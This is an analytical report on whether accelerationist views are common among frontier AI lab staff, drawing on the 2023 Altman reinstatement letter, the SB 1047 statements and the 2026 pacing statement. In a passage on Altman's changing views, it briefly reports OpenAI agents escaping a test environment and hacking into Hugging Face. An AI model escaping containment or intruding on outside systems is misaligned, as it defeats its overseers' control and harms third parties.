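# How Common Accelerationist Views Are Among AI Lab Employees: The Evidence

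## What counts as an accelerationist view, and what a count can show

An accelerationist view is the belief that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, or at least faster than they do now, and that deliberately slowing it does more harm than good. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many employees hold this view at the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

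In December 2023 The Free Press, an online newspaper, cited an unnamed source who said that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who had just threatened to quit were of the "e/acc mindset". In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, which requests tools to deliberately control the speed of AI development. By early August it had 1,324 signers, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

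These two facts are less contradictory than they seem. The same engineer could have threatened to quit in 2023 and signed in 2026 without changing any opinion, because the two acts concerned different questions. The rest of the evidence is just as indirect. It consists of surveys of AI researchers, donation records, public remarks, leaked conversations, and data on who joins and leaves the labs.

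### Effective accelerationism

The "e/acc" of the 2023 remark (pronounced "ee-ack") is short for effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats faster technological progress as a moral good. The name mocks effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members had come to fear an AI catastrophe. Two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, started e/acc in May 2022 with late-night audio conversations that at first drew fewer than ten listeners. Two months later, Jezos published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* under the name beff, basing his case on physics. He argued that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and spread it, and that this tendency produced life, intelligence and capitalism, which he saw as a kind of intelligence that moves resources to where they are useful. In his view, regulators work from crude models of this system,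 so their interventions mostly suppress the variety that lets it adapt. He concluded that people should help the process along.

Followers called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Kevin Roose wrote in *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 newspaper column, that the insult covered both people who worry about AI safety and regulators who want to slow the technology. By then the movement had wealthy supporters. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his profile and listed Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of a manifesto, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had signalled support. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" (Lichtenberg 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*).

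The movement had a few personal ties to the labs. Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had spent three years at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and The Free Press credited the e/acc logo to Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI. Two people don't show how common the view is among lab employees, and the label has since gone out of fashion. The critic Benjamin Noys, who coined the word "accelerationism" for an older current on the political left, observed in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that fewer and fewer people claim the position in debates. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, wrote on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet in 2026 that she suspected that e/acc barely exists, and that the three or so adherents she had spoken to each held a highly unorthodox view of their own.

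### Five things that go by one name

People call lab employees accelerationists for at least five reasons: they use the e/acc label, want faster progress, oppose binding regulation, think an AI catastrophe unlikely, or welcome the replacement of humans by AI. The definition includes only the wish for faster progress and the belief that deliberately slowing it does net harm. The other four often accompany this view, but counting them instead would misidentify who holds it.

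The e/acc label is the easiest sign of accelerationist views to count, because people put it in their public profiles, but its users never agreed on what it means. Io Dodds interviewed supporters soon after the OpenAI crisis for *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. The investor Nick Davidov took e/acc to mean that more progress will pay for repairing the damage progress does. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, thought that people who build AI are carrying out the thermodynamic will of the universe. Counting the label also misses people such as Altman, who did not call himself e/acc, although many saw him as the movement's poster boy in 2023.

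Expecting AI research to speed up is different from wanting it to. The people who signed the 2026 statement expect it to speed up, perhaps sharply, once AI systems do more of the research themselves, and they signed because of this.

People can oppose regulation for reasons that have little to do with pace. Antonio García Martínez, a tech founder, complained to The Free Press that large companies use AI safety as a pretext to keep start-ups from competing. Some people who want the option to slow down are also wary of government. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and added that he wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before Washington gets involved. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, also signed but hoped the instruments of governance would not sprawl, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers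 urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Low fear of catastrophe makes faster AI development more attractive, but a person can have either without the other. Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety company, told Dodds that many e/acc people either do not believe in the extinction threat "or think that it's okay". The founders of e/acc did not dismiss all risk. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Bayeslord calls reliability engineering valuable and objects to the charge that e/acc is against work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human aims. Grace thinks the real opposition to AI safety is a different kind of person, who works at OpenAI, has heard a bit about AI risk, finds the subject annoying and has never got around to thinking about it. This person has little concern about catastrophe and may have no opinion about whether AI should go faster.

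The idea of welcoming humanity's replacement comes from e/acc's founding text, in which beff professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and looked forward to minds in other materials spreading to the stars. Pandey defended this view by arguing that such a succession would be evolution, not extinction. This is the most quotable part of e/acc, but it may also be the least widely shared. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many people had declared themselves against "handoverism", the idea of giving the future over to AI. People who favour it had less reason to speak up, so his observation is only weak evidence that they are few.

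Six invented employees show how far the five can come apart.

| Invented employee | Uses label | Wants faster AI | Opposes binding rules | Thinks catastrophe unlikely | Welcomes replacement | Accelerationist view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who fears extinction but races because rivals will | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Policy analyst who opposes a state AI bill and wants a treaty | No | No | That bill only | No | No | No |
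| Recruiter who finds talk of AI risk tiresome | No | No opinion | No opinion | Yes | No | No |
| Chemist who puts the risk of disaster at 10% and thinks delay costs patients' lives | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Programmer who put "e/acc" in a profile in 2023 as a joke | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Philosopher who hopes conscious machines will succeed us, after centuries of care | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

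The engineer is the hardest case to classify, and there seem to be real people like him. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented under *Pacing the Frontier* that the world is in a deadly race that no individual actor will leave unilaterally, and concluded that everyone must coordinate to slow it. An employee of this kind may believe that a slowdown by his own lab would do harm, because less careful rivals would take the lead, and still want a slowdown that binds them all. If he would want slower progress when every lab and every country slowed together, his view is not accelerationist, even though he works on making models more capable. From outside, he looks the same as a colleague who wants speed for its own sake, which weakens any argument from revealed preference, that is, from behaviour that involves some sacrifice, such as taking a job or giving money.

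The analyst causes a different error, because a list of the bill's opponents would include both her and the chemist without distinguishing them. The chemist is the only accelerationist of the six, but she is easy to miss because she has never used the label and takes the danger seriously. Andreessen made the same moral argument in stronger terms when he called deaths that a withheld AI could have prevented a form of murder.

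### Whose views, and when

A percentage also depends on which population is counted. At a hypothetical lab, 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are research staff, the people who build or study the models. If 500 researchers sign a letter and nobody else does, 10% of employees and 50% of research staff have signed. A newspaper could accurately report either figure. The choice of population matters most at companies such as Google and Meta, where many employees don't work on frontier models.

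Pooling the labs hides differences between them in the same way. If accelerationists make up 10% of a company with 4,000 staff and 60% of a company with 1,000, they make up 20% of the two combined.

The year of a statement matters because opinions and staff both change. Altman told Jezos in 2022 that "you cannot outaccelerate me". In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which reported the second remark, still called him a leading proponent of acceleration. Someone tallying public statements would count him as an accelerationist in 2022 but perhaps not in 2026. Similarly, a remark about OpenAI's staff in 2023 doesn't cover the people OpenAI has hired since.

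### From signatures to beliefs

Open letters yield the firmest numbers, because a signature is a public act that anyone can count. Getting from signatures to beliefs takes a little algebra. Suppose that a lab's employees may sign a letter in favour of pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, including the option to slow it. Let *a* be the share of employees with an accelerationist view, *r1* the fraction of accelerationists who sign, and *r0* the fraction of everyone else who signs. The signature rate *s*, the number of signers divided by the number of people who could have signed, is then

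s = a·r1 + (1 − a)·r0

An outsider sees only *s*, and the same *s* is consistent with very different values of *a*. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 people, 100 sign (s = 10%), and none of the signers are accelerationists (r1 = 0). If one in eight non-accelerationists signed (r0 = 12.5%), there are 800 of them, and the other 200 employees are accelerationists (a = 20%). If half of the non-accelerationists signed (r0 = 50%), there are only 200 of them, and the other 800 employees are accelerationists (a = 80%).

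Solving the equation for the unknown share gives

a = (r0 − s) / (r0 − r1)

which holds as long as the two signing rates differ. With r1 = 0, the share is largest when every non-accelerationist signs (r0 = 100%), and then it equals 1 − s, or 90% in the example. It falls to zero when r0 is 10%, since then the whole lab could consist of people who are not accelerationists and mostly did not sign. So the letter by itself fixes an upper limit of 1 − s and no lower limit above zero. The limit is also a generous one. To reach it, every employee without an accelerationist view must have heard of the letter, agreed with its wording and been willing to sign it. The recruiter in the table would probably have ignored it.

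Even the upper limit depends on the assumption that accelerationists never sign, which is doubtful for the 2026 statement. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement's drafters asked only for preparation, not for a slowdown now, and that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. The Decoder found a signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis. His doubt about pacing nearly meets one half of the accelerationist definition, but he did not ask for faster progress.

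If 2% of the accelerationists in the invented lab signed, the two estimates of their share would rise from 20% and 80% to about 24% and 83%, and the upper limit would rise to about 92%. If 10% of them signed, there would be no upper limit below 100%, because a lab made up entirely of accelerationists would also produce 100 signatures.

How much a letter can show about the share of accelerationists depends on the gap between r1 and r0. If both groups are equally likely to sign, as they might be with a petition for longer parental leave, the signature rate is the same whatever that share is, so even a letter that 95% of staff signed would carry no information about it. Only outside evidence, such as a poll of non-signers or a record of how many employees saw the letter, can narrow the range of possible shares.

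### Selection bias and preference falsification

Selection bias is one of two kinds of error that affect every source on lab opinion. It arises when the people observed differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Departures are the standard example. Fortune (2024) reported on safety researchers who had left OpenAI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left because he thought the company was fairly close to human-level general AI and unready for it, and he suspected that others had left for similar reasons. Someone who interviewed only those who left would find few accelerationists. Their departure also raises the share of accelerationists among those who stay. If 100 cautious employees resign from a lab of 1,000 with 200 accelerationists, the share rises from 20% to about 22% without anyone changing their mind.

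Employers select people by their views too. Justin Murphy, a writer who calls himself an accelerationist, told The Free Press that Altman had been "pretty aggressive" in filtering out people not aligned with him. Murphy has a stake in the story and gave no numbers, but such filtering would make the staff of one lab a poor guide to another. Journalists also select whom to cover, and a colourful founder is easier to film than an engineer who has never thought about the matter. Grace noted that reporters seeking a balanced story look for an opposition to AI safety, and that a documentary on the subject gave Verdon perhaps the most screen time of its optimists.

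Preference falsification is stating in public a view other than one's private view because of social, career or legal pressure. OpenAI's staff once faced an unusually clear form of legal pressure. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage that Willison reproduced, departing employees could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars if they refused to sign the exit agreement the company then used, or if they later criticised OpenAI. Kokotajlo spoke of a "chilling effect" on people inside the company who tried to publish research on the risks. Pressure of this sort makes a lab's staff look more accelerationist than they are.

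An employer's position can also discourage accelerationists from stating their views. At Anthropic in 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed the pacing statement, so an accelerationist on the staff had some reason to sign as well, or at least to keep quiet. The launch-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 267 of the 1,134 signers as anonymous, so nearly a quarter withheld their names even though they were agreeing with their bosses.

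Both pressures change the signing rates in the formula, and the resulting error can be large. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 staff signed and r0 was 12.5%. If pressure to look cautious leads 5% of accelerationists to sign, their true share is 33%, but an analyst who assumes that none of them signed will report 20%. Fear of the employer can cause a larger error. If half of the non-accelerationists would gladly have signed, but fear holds r0 down to 12.5% and no accelerationist signs, an analyst who uses 50% as r0 will report that accelerationists are 80% of the lab, when they are 20%.

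## The 2023 OpenAI letter to reinstate Sam Altman

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. By Monday night, nearly everyone at the company had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He got his job back late on Tuesday. The Free Press's remark about the "e/acc mindset" of OpenAI's staff comes from this episode, and the letter is the obvious evidence for it.

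### The count

The published figures differ because staff signed over the course of a day. On Monday morning, the journalist Kara Swisher posted that 505 of 700 employees had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI's Lilian Weng put the number at about 650 of 770 and that her colleague Will DePue later put it at 730. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave 738 as of 5:10 pm Eastern time. The highest figure, 747 of 770 (97%) by the end of the day, comes from people with direct knowledge of the matter who spoke to the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

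Articles from early that Monday, including PYMNTS's *What Does it Mean to be Good for Humanity?* and a report in Gulf News, put the number of signatures at roughly 500 of 770 employees, or 65%. That figure was out of date within hours, and relying on it would give the false impression that about 270 employees declined to sign.

### The accelerationist reading and its one source

People were reading the crisis as a fight over acceleration before the letter existed. On the Sunday, Lichtenberg described a Silicon Valley divided into accelerationists and doomers, and quoted Beff Jezos, the e/acc founder, advising people to make sure their board was "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman had ties to effective altruism (EA). Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist organisation, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research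 centre that had money from a philanthropy close to the movement. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI*, a newsletter essay from December 2023, recounts the story that grew out of these facts, in which altruist directors try to stop a mob of excited employees, and adds that nobody yet knew what had happened. PYMNTS had already concluded on the day of the letter that the dispute did not divide cleanly into accelerationists and decelerationists.

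The Free Press went further than any of them and described almost the whole staff as e/acc. It attributed this to "a source" without giving the person's job, connection to OpenAI or basis for the claim.

It is hard to see how anyone could have known this, since nobody appears to have polled the staff. An OpenAI employee might have known the opinions of a few dozen colleagues. An investor or friend of the company would have known fewer, mostly those of executives and of staff who posted online. The staff who posted were probably not typical. DePue, for example, who announced the count of 730, had also designed the e/acc logo. The source may have inferred the claim from the letter, in which case the remark adds no further evidence. The claim also wrongly implies that all 770 employees had threatened to quit.

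### Why people signed

The directors gave staff almost no reason for the dismissal. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, reported that they had not explained themselves even inside the company. According to Fortune (2023), the letter's signers accused the board of failing to provide evidence against Altman and told the directors, "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The passages that reporters quoted from the letter do not mention the speed of AI development.

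Fuller reasons came out much later. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected (Tabios, 2026). He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman in a 52-page document, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. These complaints are mainly about honesty rather than how fast to build AI, though they bear on safety because a board can't oversee a company that misleads it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI,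 testified that he never got the details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*, and a junior engineer deciding whether to sign the letter that Monday would have known less than he did.

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then within three days signed the letter calling for his return. In court he called this a "Hail Mary" and said, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed. She testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had wanted Altman to stay, although she thought he was deceptive. She testified that he had once falsely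 told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

Both were speaking two and a half years after the event, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably. Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified. But neither had much to gain from saying they had backed Altman despite distrusting him.

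Sutskever is also the clearest case of a signer who cared about safety, since he left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, a start-up aiming to develop advanced AI safely. The press named few other signers, but only 23 people had not signed by Monday night. If OpenAI had 50 employees working on safety, at least 27 of them signed, even in the extreme case where all 23 non-signers worked on safety.

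Employees also had a financial reason to sign. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fall through or the price to drop, according to a copy of the story in The Loadstar. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. It was back on track once he returned, and *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. Divided evenly among 770 people, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. The actual split would have been uneven, and some of the money would have gone to former employees and other investors,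 but many signers clearly had a lot to lose.

One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeats the remark. Because it is one anonymous person's opinion, it is no better as a sample than The Free Press's source, but it is better evidence in one respect, since the employee was describing their own situation.

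Some staff also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, according to the technology site Wccftech. This is believable because about 240 of the 747 signers joined after two-thirds of the company already had, when anyone who refused risked being on a short list of holdouts that Altman might read if he came back. Senior leaders faced pressure too. Staff had pushed Sutskever to change sides over the weekend, The Irish Times reported. Toner later said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realising that she was the one who would decide it, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

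Loyalty is hard to distinguish from peer pressure because both produce the same public gestures. On Saturday, in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts", most employees declared their support for Altman and for Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had resigned after the board removed him as chairman. On Monday several posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which is about colleagues rather than the pace of AI. A few researchers quit, including Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had helped lead the work on GPT-4. Peer pressure is unlikely to explain their resignations, but they could reflect loyalty, anger or a belief in Altman's plans.

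The threat to quit carried little risk for everyone else, because Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", DailyAI reported, and many employees were relieved that they never had to move. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of what staff wanted, since they gave up nothing by signing and most seem to have hoped they would not have to follow through.

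The same person could have been angry with the board, worried about a mortgage, fond of their team and eager for AI to go faster. All but the last of these motives applied to cautious employees as much as to accelerationists, so signing the letter doesn't by itself show that someone was an accelerationist.

### What a 97% signature rate implies

Substituting the count into the formula for signature rates gives 0.97 = a·r1 + (1 − a)·r0. If every accelerationist signed (r1 = 1), the share of accelerationists, a, depends entirely on the fraction of the others who signed, r0.

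| Fraction of non-accelerationists who signed | Implied share of accelerationists at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 97% | about 0% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 40% | 95% |

Nobody knows the signing rate among non-accelerationists (the left-hand column) to within five percentage points, and a five-point change is enough to move the estimated share of accelerationists from zero to well over a third. The estimate also depends heavily on when the signatures were counted. If 95% of non-accelerationists signed, the 747 signatures at the end of Monday imply that 40% of staff were accelerationists, while the 738 at 5:10 pm imply 17%, though opinions about AI are unlikely to have changed in those few hours.

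Accelerationists may also have been less likely to sign than other employees. Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, opposed companies like OpenAI developing AI in secret and wanted it open to everyone. An employee who shared that view had less reason than most to rescue OpenAI or move to Microsoft. If 95% of accelerationists and 98% of other employees signed, accelerationists would have made up about a third of the company.

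Individual signatures are just as uninformative. Suppose an employee had a 20% chance of being an accelerationist before the letter. If all accelerationists and 90% of the others signed, learning that this employee signed raises the chance to 22%. A refusal would be much stronger evidence about a person's views, but at most 23 employees refused, and no one has published their reasons.

### The case for reading it as a vote for speed

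The letter can still reasonably be read as evidence of accelerationist views. The signers demanded that every director resign, although OpenAI's founders had set up a nonprofit board so that somebody could put the mission ahead of profit. News reports that weekend linked Altman's dismissal to worries about how quickly he was releasing and selling AI. The reports may have been wrong, but employees read them too, and many probably believed that they were choosing between speed and caution when they sided with Altman. Their alternative was to go on building the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Nearly the whole staff opposed the directors, who had taken the position that the destruction of the company "would be consistent with the mission".

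The letter shows that staff wanted OpenAI to continue, which is weaker than wanting AI to be developed as fast as possible. Someone who wants every lab to slow down together could still object to their own employer collapsing over a weekend. They might even have signed for the sake of safety, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would still have controlled OpenAI but not the people building the models.

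The letter does support the narrower conclusion that almost nobody at OpenAI in November 2023 would openly stand by the board at the risk of losing the company. At most 3% of the staff refused to sign, and some of the 23 people who didn't sign may have been on holiday. But some of the 97% who signed may have privately sympathised with the board. Sutskever signed even though he had spent a year building the case against Altman.

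## The 2024 employee statement for California's SB 1047

In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former AI lab employees signed a statement supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. Some of them were publicly contradicting their employers. The statement was more closely related to acceleration than the demand OpenAI's staff had made ten months earlier for Altman's return as chief executive.

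### The bill and the companies

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model. Before release, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill protected employees who reported dangerous models, and it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

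OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while xAI supported it, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post written from the supporters' side. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Anthropic (2024) had asked for amendments and got many of them. On 21 August it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

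The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

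### The statement and its signers

The signers published their statement on 9 September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quotes their warning that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and their view that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* quotes them calling the bill "a meaningful step forward". The passages that reporters quoted don't mention how fast companies should develop AI.

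Tech.co counted 113 signers and Axios around 120. Axios may have rounded up, or people may have added their names between the two counts. Late signers would also explain the figure of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published after the veto. That phrase is misleading because many of the signers no longer worked at a lab, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before.

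Of the 113, 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill, according to a report in The San Francisco Standard that Tech.co quoted. Google DeepMind employed 19 of them, OpenAI 15 and Meta three. The other 76 were a mixture of former staff, anonymous signers and employees of Anthropic and xAI, and the reporters did not say how many belonged to each group. They named six of these people:

- Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic
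- Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI
- Hinton
- Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI
- Jan Leike, who had helped lead an OpenAI safety team and had since moved to Anthropic

Leike is both a former employee of one lab and a current employee of another, so even a full list of names could not be separated cleanly into current and former staff.

The 37 are the most informative signers. OpenAI employees who signed were publicly contradicting a company that was lobbying against the bill, whereas Anthropic signers were agreeing with their company's published position, though with less hesitation than the company.

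### Signature rates

The 15 OpenAI signers amount to a signature rate of 1.9%, based on the 770 employees that the Financial Times reported in November 2023, the nearest firm headcount. OpenAI was hiring quickly, so the true rate in September 2024 was probably lower. With 1,500 employees, for example, it would have been 1%.

Anonymous signers could raise the rate, since the Standard appears to have counted them separately from the 37. Excluding the six people named above, 70 signers remain unidentified. Even if all 70 had been OpenAI employees, the rate would have been only 11% of the 2023 headcount. The actual rate must have been far lower, because the 70 also included alumni and staff of other labs.

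The signing rates at the other two companies were also low. Google DeepMind employed more than 950 people, so its 19 signers were less than 2% of its staff. Meta had tens of thousands of employees, but even if only 300 of them had built its models, its three signers would be 1% of that group.

A signing rate as low as OpenAI's 1.9% is compatible with almost any share of accelerationists. Assuming no accelerationists there signed, the formula from the opening section puts them at about 3% of the company if 2% of the other employees signed, about half if 4% signed, and about four-fifths if 10% signed.

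Far more Californians supported the bill than signed a petition for it. Astral Codex Ten reported a poll, whose wording both sides had helped write, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among tech workers. The sponsors counted just over 7,000 signatures on the petition, or about one for every 5,000 Californians. Lab employees had more at stake than the average resident and were likelier to sign something, but the gap between support and signatures is so large that a low signature rate is weak evidence of how many of them approved.

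### Does a signature show a non-accelerationist?

The signers endorsed binding rules that opponents expected to slow AI down. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in the company's letter opposing the bill that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Someone who wanted faster AI and agreed with Kwon's prediction would not have signed the statement.

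But many supporters did not think the bill would slow anything much. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "remarkably light-touch", pointing out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to train or release a model. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 22 August, that AI developers had already promised most of the same measures voluntarily, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that the main difference was that the bill would hold them to it. An employee who accepted this could want AI developed as fast as possible and still sign, believing that a few safety tests would take little time.

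The bill's whistleblower protection was another reason to sign. The law at the time mainly covered employees who reported violations of state law, according to The Markup, whereas the bill would have let them tell the attorney general about a model capable of critical harm even if nobody had broken a law. Lab employees could want that protection whatever they thought about how fast AI should be developed.

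If an employee had a 50% chance of being an accelerationist, and non-accelerationists were ten times as likely to sign, a signature would lower that chance to 9%. If non-accelerationists were only twice as likely to sign, it would lower the chance to 33%. The ratio seems closer to ten for the 37 people who contradicted their employers, since someone who wanted faster AI would have had little reason to take that risk for a bill that might slow it. So nearly all of them were probably not accelerationists, but this conclusion applies only to those 37 people.

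### Does silence show an accelerationist?

If, as assumed above, 2% of non-accelerationists and 0.2% of accelerationists signed, then learning that an employee did not sign raises the chance that they are an accelerationist only from 50% to 50.5%. Not signing is very weak evidence of accelerationist views, because few people in either group signed and the rest had many possible reasons not to.

The best-documented reason is fear of the employer. In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred staff from criticising them over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. The signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The way they signed supports this:

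| Group | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

Every current OpenAI employee on the list withheld their name, while most of the former ones gave theirs. The numbers are very small, and people who sign a letter about retaliation are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. But OpenAI's exit agreements had penalised criticism, which gave these people a concrete reason to worry. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in August that the company had also fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. OpenAI spokespeople told The Markup that the company had removed the non-disparagement terms and that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies.

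Fear seems to have been less of a deterrent to signing the September statement. Fifteen current OpenAI employees signed it, apparently under their own names, when none had done so in June. The removal of the exit terms and the presence of a hundred other signers may have helped. The statement was also safer to sign because it praised a bill and accused no one. Still, an unknown number of employees agreed with it but did not sign because they thought opposing their employer's lobbying would harm their careers. Those on work visas tied to their jobs risked more, since being fired could end their right to stay in the country. Nobody appears to have counted how many people either concern deterred.

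Other employees may have supported regulation but doubted this bill. Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's aim of safe development but that Congress should regulate frontier models, because federal agencies have the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons and a patchwork of state laws would be hard to follow. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI's objections did not seem to be in good faith, since Congress had shown no sign of acting. An engineer who found Kwon persuasive, or who agreed with Newsom that the law should look at how a system is used, could have declined to sign while favouring strict federal rules. Even Anthropic, which had negotiated over the text, was unsure about the bill.

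Many employees may never have had the chance to sign. Reporters named several prominent safety researchers among the signers, which suggests that the statement circulated through their networks. A salesperson or data-centre engineer might have heard of it only from the news. If 200 OpenAI employees had seen it beforehand, the 15 who signed would be 7.5% of those who could have. Some people who did see it would have had no opinion on a state bill, which seems especially likely at Google DeepMind, since its headquarters are in London.

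### The letter asking for a veto

Opponents of the bill also circulated a letter for people to sign. *Open Letter*, addressed to Newsom and headed "Please Veto Senate Bill 1047", had 228 signatures in a version dated 16 September. (The page gives the year as 2023, before the bill existed.) At least four people appear twice. Anyone could sign through an online form and enter their own job title, and most signatories were start-up founders, investors, academics or engineers at companies outside the frontier labs. Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder, signed as head of his own company and wrote that the bill would "severely hamper AI innovation".

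Five signers gave a frontier lab or its parent company as their employer. Lukasz Kaiser was at OpenAI, three others were at Meta, and one was a software engineer at Google. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, but as a professor at New York University.

| Company | Position on the bill | Current staff known to have backed the bill | Current staff known to have asked for a veto |
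|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 | 1 |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Opposed | 19 | 1 |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 | 4, counting LeCun |
| Anthropic | Qualified support | At least 2 | 0 |
| xAI | Support | At least 1 | 0 |

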